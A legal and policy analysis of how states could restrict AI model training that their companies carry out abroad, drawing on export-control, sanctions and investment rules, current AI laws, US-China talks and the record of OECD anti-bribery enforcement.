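The nationality principle did not support US jurisdiction over Sensor, because Sensor was a Dutch company. A 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and the Netherlands treated companies formed under Dutch law as Dutch. The court indicated that Americans who set up a foreign company to evade an embargo would be treated differently, but it saw no sign of that.

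The protective principle did not justify jurisdiction either, because the embargo served a foreign policy aim and did not protect American security or creditworthiness. The effects principle did not apply because a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect in the United States.

This was a single lower-court judgment in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind anyone outside the Netherlands. Appleton reads Barcelona Traction as casting doubt on the ownership test without ruling it out, since the International Court said that no absolute test had found general acceptance. Still, the pipeline dispute seems to have influenced American lawyers. A 1981 draft of the Third Restatement would have allowed the United States to apply its laws to foreign companies that its nationals substantially owned or controlled. Under the final 1987 text,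 a state may not ordinarily do this. There are exceptions where a major national programme can work only if it covers foreign subsidiaries, but a conflict with the host state's law weighs against making one.

A limit on training would be easier to justify than the pipeline embargo was, because its purpose would be closer to security than to foreign policy and because it would be useless if any firm could avoid it by registering a subsidiary. The Sensor court's remark about evasion would also support a rule against shell companies. But a host state that had promised its tenants freedom to train could order the subsidiary to carry on, as France did in 1982.

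A host state can also weaken the control test by taking control of a subsidiary away from its foreign parent. In 1965 the US Treasury tried to stop a French subsidiary of the truck-trailer maker Fruehauf from supplying equipment for trucks bound for China. The American parent, which owned two-thirds of the subsidiary and held five of its eight board seats, told it to cancel the contract. The three French directors went to court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. The Treasury then accepted that the parent no longer controlled its subsidiary and imposed no penalty.

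### Ownership rules today

Voetelink (2022) calls the United States without doubt the state most active in controlling exports by foreign persons. It has kept using ownership and control in its trade laws, most clearly in its sanctions on Iran. Since 2012, foreign companies that Americans own or control have had to follow most of the rules in those sanctions that bind Americans. An American company owns a foreign company under these rules if it holds at least half of the shares by vote or value, and controls it if it holds a majority of board seats or otherwise directs its decisions.

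If the subsidiary breaks the rules, the civil penalty falls on its American parent. This removes much of the practical difficulty of 1982, because the parent is American by any test and has assets in the United States. The laws still conflict, however. The EU forbids its companies to comply with the American sanctions it has listed, including those on Iran, so a European subsidiary may break European law by following the rules its parent has to impose. Under anti-bribery law, a parent's liability for a foreign subsidiary often depends on what the parent knew or authorised.

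Export controls use ownership differently. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that suppliers generally may not sell to without a licence. For years a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. BIS closed that gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The stakes of several listed firms are added together, and the restrictions pass down the chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule would cover all three, although the listed company's indirect stake in the third would be only 25%.

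The rule restricts what others may sell to the subsidiary. It does not claim that the subsidiary belongs to the United States or tell it what to do, so it avoids the question at the centre of the Sensor case. But firms can easily arrange their ownership to stay below a fixed percentage. Inspur's one-third stake in the parent of the server maker Aivres, for example, would be below the threshold.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks before Washington suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the truce also ends. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS neither withdrew nor revised the rule, so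 it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts. For now, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list can buy goods that its listed parent can't, unless some other rule stops the sale. If a home state suspended its limits on training in a similar trade deal, its treaty partners would have little to rely on.

### Companies that move: the Manus case

A company can also change its nationality. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for about $2 billion.

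Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The regulators included the commerce ministry, the competition authority and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, although Meta had already completed it and begun using the technology.

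The legal grounds for the order are only partly clear. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, reports an investigation into whether the deal broke laws on export control and technology transfer. But the order concerned foreign investment, which suggests that the NDRC used its power to review investments for national security. International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* claims, without naming a statute, that Chinese law treats technology built in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset wherever the owner is registered. It also says that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company, whereas other reports describe layoffs in China during the move to Singapore.

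Meta's acquisition of Manus was undone, although one person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that a finished deal is hard to undo and that the order was mostly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit with President Trump. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some users' data generated since 29 December, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called it a rare unwinding of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

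Manus had moved its registration and headquarters to Singapore, so it was Singaporean by two of the four tests. China's case seems to have rested on where the technology was developed. That is close to the idea, rejected by the European Community in 1982, that technology keeps a nationality after it leaves a country. But China didn't need to win that argument in court, because two of the founders were within its reach. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". They may also conclude that they should start somewhere else, and Beijing would have far less leverage over a developer with no founders, staff or assets in China.

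### Citizens and the people who give the orders

A person's nationality is easier to establish than a company's. Citizenship is normally on record, and changing it takes much longer than registering a company. A state can therefore fill some of the gaps in its company rules by putting duties on its citizens. US export rules already do this for certain kinds of help with foreign weapons and chip production.

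The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, places duties on both American people and American companies. It restricts their investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies, and it identifies some of those companies by the compute used to train their AI systems. Americans may not invest in a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They must notify the Treasury if the figure is above 10^23. The rule also covers systems trained with less compute if they are meant for particular uses, such as military ones. The thresholds apply wherever the chips are.

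Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, if its principal place of business is there, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of it. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer is therefore covered. A company that moved to Singapore, as Manus did, would also be covered if Chinese citizens still held at least half of its shares.

The US rule covers US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone who is in the United States. It restricts foreign subsidiaries indirectly, by requiring an American parent to take all reasonable steps to stop any foreign entity it controls from making an investment that would be illegal for the parent itself. The Treasury can consider steps such as using voting rights, training staff and setting up internal checks. The duty falls on a company whose nationality nobody disputes,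 though the subsidiary's host state may still object to the result.

The rule also covers Americans who work for foreign companies. They may not knowingly direct an investment by a foreign firm that would be illegal for an American to make. This applies to people, such as directors and senior executives, who have the authority to make the decision or take a substantial part in it, and who use that authority. An American who stays out of the decision complies with the rule, and the foreign firm can still make the investment.

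Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, and gives the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations. Neither the Act nor the 2025 rule limits training itself, so an American company could train a model of any size in Malaysia without breaking either.

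A training limit could use the same method. State A would forbid its companies from training above the limit, require them to keep the foreign entities they control below it, and forbid its citizens from directing such a run for anyone else. That would cover the subsidiary in state C without claiming that it belongs to state A. It would work less well where a firm held only a minority stake in a joint venture, or paid an unrelated foreign company to do the training, unless the law also banned commissioning a run. If the rule for citizens covered only people with authority over the decision, it would probably miss junior staff, such as engineers who fly abroad with the data and start the run as instructed.

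## Does any law or agreement today limit what a firm may train abroad?

No law or treaty in force in early December 2026 appears to forbid a company from training an AI model above a given size, whether at home or abroad. Existing AI laws require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. Most apply when a developer offers its model to people in a jurisdiction, so a company that trains abroad and never releases the model in that jurisdiction has few or no duties under its laws. Some American state laws go further and can apply to a company just for developing a model.

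### What brings a developer under each law

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, regardless of where they are "established or located" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market don't count as general-purpose models.

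The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, wherever the chips were. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. It must then test the model, reduce any Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider that meets these duties may train a model of any size.

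California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a developer who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it doesn't mention where the computers are. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally, including models they never release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

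SB 53 does not say how far it applies outside California. California courts apply a presumption, similar to the federal one, that the state's laws do not cover conduct elsewhere. A San Francisco company that trained a model in Johor would have trouble relying on that presumption, because it would write and publish its safety plan in California. A Chinese company with no office in the state would have a much better case for relying on it.

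New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to bring its duties closer to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The words "in part" could matter for training abroad. If managers in Manhattan plan and direct a run in Malaysia, New York could argue that they developed the model partly in New York, much as a country could make it an offence to direct a foreign run from its own territory.

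Two other state measures add little on this point. Illinois' SB 315 also targets frontier developers. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers that applied, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in a lawsuit. Because certification was voluntary, the bill wouldn't have limited training anywhere.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, expressly claims effects-based jurisdiction over acts abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. Its main safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP, subject to further conditions in a government decree, and larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. A training run abroad probably has no effect on Korean users until the developer offers them the model, so in practice the Korean law also depends on release.

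China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures include rules about training, such as a duty to use data from lawful sources, but these apply only to providers of these services. They would apply if Alibaba trained a model in Malaysia and released it in China, but not if the model were only for foreign customers.

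| Law | What triggers it | Unreleased model trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations, or starting to | Covered if the developer has a clear link to California |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | Covered if some of the development took place in New York |
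| South Korea AI Basic Act | An effect on the Korean market or Korean users | Probably not covered |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Not covered |

None of these laws depends on the developer's nationality, although nationality is a home state's strongest ground for jurisdiction. The US outbound investment rule does depend on nationality, but it restricts investment, not training.

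### Two firms that train abroad

Suppose a French company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in Johor and sells access to it only in Asia. The run uses ten times the compute at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, yet the company is not a provider under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, because it has placed nothing on the EU market. International law would allow France to regulate the run, but the AI Act does not cover it.

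The company might still come under other parts of the Act as a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, if its staff in Paris use a system built on the model. Deployers' duties cover how they use the system, not how anyone trained the model. The Act's preamble also says that the duties on models do not apply when a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

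Someone other than the developer might bring the model to Europe. The Act has duties for importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields points out that they cover AI systems, not general-purpose models. Commission guidelines from 2025 partly close this gap. If a developer has clearly ruled out the EU market, and another company builds the model into a system and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider and would have to document a training run it had no part in.

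If a Chinese company trained the same model in the same data centre and sold it to businesses in Germany, all the duties on providers would apply, and the company would have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and could order it to take the model off the market. So the Act puts more duties on a Chinese company that sells in Europe than on a French one that doesn't, even if they train identical models on the same chips. That makes sense for a law about products but would make much less sense for a limit on training, because a company can misuse a model, or have it stolen, without ever putting it on sale.

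The Chinese company would also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of having their works copied for data mining. The Act requires this of every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, the duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that this would include countries with laxer rules on data mining.

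The recital goes well beyond ordinary copyright law. Getty had to drop its training claim in England, whereas under the recital a developer can't escape the duty by copying in another country. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the aim as preventing developers from choosing countries with weaker rules, and notes that this may conflict with the territorial nature of copyright. But a recital can only help courts interpret an EU law, not create a duty by itself, and the article it explains requires only a policy. The Commission could presumably punish a company for having no policy or ignoring it, but it seems doubtful that it could punish one for copying in Malaysia that Malaysian law allowed.

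Even so, the recital is the clearest example in these laws of a government using access to its market to regulate how a company trains abroad. A government could make a FLOP limit a condition of sale in the same way, but that would not affect military models or models that a company keeps for itself.

### What governments have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between President Trump and six American companies, and no foreign government is a party. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Because the promises come from the companies, they could cover training in any country. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its controls and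 audits do not limit how large a model a company may train.

The first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on training either.

Talks between the United States and China matter more for any limit on training abroad, because the companies most able to train frontier models come from these two countries. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

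The United States and China announced two modest steps, a channel for AI incidents and another round of their dialogue in November to discuss risks and benefits (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wanted to know whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Either government could use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous training run abroad, but only if it already knew about the run.

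On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action and that AI should not make such decisions alone (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

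The evidence for that agreement is thin. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the Shenzhen understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even a detailed, binding version would cover how armies use AI, not how it is trained.

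Trump also told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would introduce "certain" joint safety measures, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек...*. He did not say what they were. Shortly after the Shenzhen summit, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be held on 27 November. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December.

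Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in discussing a limit on training. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected Western calls to slow down and said that development came first (72News' *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026)). He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or go beyond their design. He is only one adviser, but his view fits Beijing's emphasis on wider access to AI. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is less ambitious than limiting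 training and probably more realistic.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some in Congress want stricter measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for legislation to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Congress has not yet passed such a law.

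The binding rule that bears most directly on training abroad is the American rule on remote access to chips, which limits who may use the hardware. A Chinese company can need a licensed data centre to train even a fairly small model, while the rule sets no upper limit on what an American company trains there.

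## What has anti-bribery law shown about policing firms abroad?

No treaty limits AI training yet, but since 1999 an anti-corruption treaty has obliged its members to punish companies that bribe foreign officials, even when the money changes hands in another country. Like AI training abroad, foreign bribery happens outside the home state, often through a local subsidiary or agent, and a government that forbids either may worry that its firms will lose business to firms from less strict countries. The treaty's 46 members have laws against foreign bribery, but only a few have enforced them vigorously. The United States, which did the most enforcement, now does much less.

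### How an American law became a treaty

In the mid-1970s, after investigations that followed the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the first national law to make it a crime to bribe another country's officials. The Act also requires companies whose shares trade in the United States to keep accurate accounts, because companies often record bribes as other expenses, such as consultants' fees.

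According to Tarun's *The FCPA's Expansive Jurisdiction*, Congress originally limited the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) to US companies and individuals. American firms complained that the Act put them at a disadvantage, since no other major exporter had such a law and some, including Germany and France, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Nearly ten years later, on 17 December 1997, 33 countries signed the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions*.

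Under its main rule, the Convention would take effect only after ratification by five of the ten largest exporters that together accounted for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports. Several large competitors would therefore come under the same rules at about the same time. Congress brought American law into line through *The International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998*, which opens by giving its purpose as improving "the competitiveness of American business".

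The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 originally required some use of American mail, telephones or other interstate commerce, so a US citizen who arranged and paid a bribe entirely abroad could escape it. The 1998 amendment used nationality jurisdiction to remove that requirement for US nationals and companies acting outside the country. It also used territorial jurisdiction to cover anyone, of any nationality, who did something on US soil to further a bribe, according to *United States*, the OECD's first review of how the country had carried out the Anti-Bribery Convention.

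### What the Convention obliges a state to do

Each country that has joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business, whether the briber acts directly or through intermediaries. Under the convention's official commentaries, members' laws should have "functional equivalence", meaning that they should work about equally well but don't need to be identical.

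Article 2 requires states to make companies liable for bribery, as well as the people who work for them. In countries where companies cannot be held criminally liable, Article 3 allows other penalties, such as regulatory fines, if they are severe enough to deter. Neither article specifies when a parent company is liable for bribery by its subsidiary, so each state decides.

Article 4 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires each member to be able to prosecute bribery if any part of the offence happens on its territory. A member must also cover bribes that its nationals pay abroad, but only if it already prosecutes its nationals for other crimes abroad. Britain traditionally punished few crimes committed abroad, so it could join without covering such bribes, and Parliament did not extend the law to them until 2001. If more than one member has jurisdiction over a case and one of them asks,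 they must consult about who should prosecute. Each member must also review whether its jurisdiction is wide enough to be effective.

Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention leaves investigations and prosecutions to each state's ordinary rules, but forbids the authorities to consider the national economic interest, relations with another state or the suspect's identity. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating payments by the arms maker BAE Systems to Saudi officials. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and the British government said that British lives were at risk. Britain's highest court ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. Article 5 doesn't mention national security, and a government that wanted to protect an AI developer would probably also cite security risks.

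Article 12 requires members to monitor one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery, which normally meets four times a year. Officials from other member states examine each country's laws and then how well its prosecutors use them. No country can veto the findings about itself, and the group publishes every report, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). The group cannot fine a government that ignores its advice.

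Peer pressure had a clear effect on Britain. In 2008 the Working Group publicly criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery laws, and warned that business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act two years later. Spain has moved more slowly. By the time of a follow-up report, it had fully carried out 15 of the 70 recommendations it received in 2022 and done nothing about 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Belgian courts have convicted only five people since 2013, and Belgium has not sanctioned any company, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*.

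The Convention also requires members to help with one another's investigations, and in criminal cases they may not refuse because of bank secrecy. A state that refuses to extradite someone only because that person is its citizen must refer the case to its own prosecutors.

### Subsidiaries, agents and the Hoskins case

Companies often pay bribes through other people. Customs brokers working for Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural trading company, paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 between 2013 and 2019 to overlook problems with its shipments. The brokers then billed Scoular for "reinspection", according to McBride in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*. The FCPA covers payments through an agent if the company knows the agent will pass the money on as a bribe, and deliberately avoiding that knowledge is no defence.

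Foreign subsidiaries of American companies are harder to cover because the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does not treat them as American companies. Its bribery rules apply to a foreign subsidiary only if the subsidiary acts on US territory, has securities listed in the United States, or acts as the agent of its parent or another company the Act covers. The parent is liable if it authorised the bribe, or if it controlled the subsidiary so closely that the subsidiary was acting as its agent.

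The accounting rules fill part of this gap. A listed parent must keep accurate accounts for the subsidiaries it controls, so the authorities can penalise it for a false entry in a subsidiary's books without proving that head office knew of the bribe. A home state could similarly require a company to record all the compute its group rents worldwide. It could then punish a false record even if it couldn't prove who ordered a forbidden training run.

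The FCPA's limits became clearer in United States v. Hoskins. Lawrence Hoskins was a British citizen who worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. American prosecutors accused him of approving payments to consultants who bribed Indonesian officials so that Alstom's American subsidiary and its partners would win a $118 million power-station contract. He had not travelled to the United States during the scheme, and he did not work for the American subsidiary. The prosecutors argued that he was guilty of conspiracy because he had worked with people the Act did cover.

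In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument. It concluded that Congress, by listing the kinds of people who could commit the offence, had meant to leave out foreigners who fitted none of the descriptions. The prosecutors could still try to prove that Hoskins had been an agent of the American subsidiary, and in 2019 a jury convicted him. But the trial judge overturned the FCPA convictions, and in 2022 the appeals court upheld her decision because there was too little evidence that the subsidiary could control what he did. His money laundering convictions stood.

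A training limit that covered only a state's own companies and citizens could leave the same gap. A Singaporean manager at a Malaysian subsidiary might plan a forbidden run with colleagues in state A, and state A's courts might hold that its law covered the colleagues but not the manager. State A could avoid this by making it an offence for anyone to conspire with its nationals to exceed the limit.

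### The offence of failing to prevent bribery

Section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if a person "associated" with it pays a bribe anywhere in the world to win business for it. Prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone at head office knew about the bribe. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, which can include an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. The offence applies to companies formed in the United Kingdom and to foreign companies that do part of their business there.

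The company's only defence is to prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery. The Act does not define the phrase, but government guidance from 2011 recommends steps such as assessing risks, checking agents, training staff and monitoring the results, in proportion to the company's size and the risks it faces.

Courts have rarely had to decide what counts as adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff, which had argued that a firm of its size did not need elaborate ones. Larger companies usually settle. In May 2026 the defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £10 million in fines and £4.8 million in costs over bribery allegations in Oman and Algeria, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). Its deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charges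 while the company meets certain conditions, was the Serious Fraud Office's first since 2021.

An offence of failing to prevent an unlawful training run would suit rented computers well. State A would not have to prove who in the group approved the run, or that the subsidiary in state C was legally a state A company. The offence could also cover an unrelated contractor that the firm paid to train a model. The weakness of the defence is that a company whose sensible controls failed would be innocent, even though the model had been trained.

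### How much enforcement there has been

By the end of 2024, the Convention's members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD. They had imposed another 201 civil and administrative sanctions. Across 46 members and 26 years, the criminal cases average fewer than one person per member per year. Sixteen members had never reported any sanction. New criminal sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year after that. Cases against companies account for much of the recent growth, probably because more countries now allow settlements without a trial.

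Transparency International, a campaign group, compares each exporter's enforcement of anti-bribery law with its share of world exports. It listed seven active enforcers in *Over half of global exports come from countries that fail to punish* (2018) and four in *World's largest exporters fail to punish bribery in foreign markets* (2020). Only Switzerland and the United States remained in *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022).

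| Year | Active enforcers | Share of world exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | About 27% |
| 2020 | Israel, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 16.5% |
| 2022 | Switzerland, United States | 11.8% |

The United Kingdom, with 3.4% of world exports, fell to moderate enforcement in 2022, as did Israel, according to OCCRP's *Transparency International*. Another 38 countries and territories, with 55% of exports, had little or no enforcement, including China, which is not a party to the Convention. The pandemic slowed investigations, but Transparency International UK's *Report finds just two of world's 47 biggest exporters actively enforce* dates the decline from 2018. The ratings are based on enforcement cases, not on how much bribery occurs, so a country whose companies had stopped bribing would also score badly,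 though that is unlikely to explain 38 low scores at once.

There is less evidence on whether companies now pay fewer bribes. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam and found that those from member countries bribed less after the Working Group began its third round of reviews, which focused on enforcement. However, the encyclopedia article *OECD Anti Bribery Convention* mentions a 2021 study suggesting that the Convention may have increased bribery by firms from non-member countries. A training limit with few members could have a similar effect if outside firms rented the data centres that members' firms had to give up.

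Several states have acted together in the largest cases. The Brazilian construction group Odebrecht admitted in 2016 that it had paid about $788 million in bribes in a dozen countries. Odebrecht and its petrochemical affiliate Braskem agreed to pay at least $3.5 billion to the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, according to Miller & Chevalier. BloombergQuint's *Foreign Bribery Crackdowns Haven't Dented Practice, Report Says* gives $2.6 billion, which appears to be Odebrecht's part alone, after a reduction for what it could afford. Brazil was to receive about $2.39 billion of that, Switzerland $116 million and the United States $93 million.

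Such a deal works only if each country's law allows settlements, evidence sharing and credit for penalties paid elsewhere, according to anticor.world's (2026) summary of an OECD report. The Odebrecht deal also depended on the home state's continued support. In 2023 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ruled that the country's courts could not use the evidence Odebrecht had handed over, and he later suspended its fine.

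### The American pause

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to start no new FCPA cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review all existing ones. The order, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that "overexpansive and unpredictable" enforcement harms the competitiveness of American companies and therefore national security. American firms had made much the same complaint before 1997, when their foreign competitors faced no such laws.

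The order is difficult to reconcile with Article 5, which forbids taking national economic interest into account. The US government could answer that Article 5 governs decisions in particular cases and leaves it free to set general priorities. But the order had officials review every open case and asked for new guidelines that put American competitiveness first.

The Justice Department ended the pause early, on 9 June 2025, with its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Prosecutors must now consider whether a bribe was connected to drug cartels, harmed identifiable American companies or threatened national security, and how serious the misconduct was. They should also consider whether another country is willing and able to prosecute. The department says it doesn't choose targets by nationality, though it adds in a footnote that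 foreign companies have committed the most blatant bribery. The test of harm to American companies will probably lead prosecutors to foreign companies more often than to American ones.

Prosecutions have continued at a much lower rate. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, two of them against companies, and one case that the department declined to prosecute in return for repayment of profits. That was the lowest total since the law firm began counting in 2010. The department's list of corporate cases for 2026 contained only Scoular, which agreed in July to pay more than $10 million, according to McBride. Some of the activity still comes from investigations that began before 2025 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also kept pursuing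 individuals. One, a former aircraft-maintenance sales manager, pleaded guilty in October, more than 13 years after the department announced the charges. The police had found him in Panama in May.

In May 2026 the US Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss its charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, who was indicted with others in 2024 over an alleged bribery scheme worth about $265 million to win solar energy contracts in India. Prosecutors later argued that India was better placed to deal with the matter. According to press reports relayed by Miller & Chevalier, Adani's lawyers had mentioned a $10 billion investment in the United States, but the department denied that this influenced its decision. The judge was still examining the request in July. India isn't a member of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, so it wouldn't face criticism in the Convention's peer reviews if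 it did nothing.

In the same month, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on Brazilian imports, partly because its trade officials had found that Brazil did too little about bribery and corruption. The Convention provides for no such penalty. A powerful state could likewise impose tariffs on a country that let its firms train forbidden models abroad. Other governments might not take the powerful state's complaint very seriously if it had also stopped enforcing the limit on its own firms.

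### How far the comparison holds for AI training

Fear of less strict rivals has affected both anti-bribery law and AI regulation. The United States cut back its anti-bribery enforcement for the sake of competitiveness, even though its main trading partners in Europe had long had the same rules. The pressure to relax limits on AI training would be greater, because a government may believe those limits give up a military or economic advantage over a rival state, whereas a company that refuses to bribe may lose a contract.

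Peer review might work better for training than it does for bribery, because only a few countries have developers that could attempt a frontier run, whereas thousands of companies in every member state export goods. Reviewers could ask each government what its developers had trained abroad and compare the answers with records of chip sales and data-centre leases. But a review every few years would come long after most training runs had finished, and a government could not report a run it did not know about.

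A host state may also have much less reason to hand over evidence about AI training than about bribery. Bribing officials is almost always illegal in the country where it happens, so the host state can hardly defend it in public, even if some of its officials profit. A country that rents out data centres may see nothing wrong with a large training run and may want the income. Many extradition treaties require that an act be a crime in both countries, which could protect suspects in AI cases.

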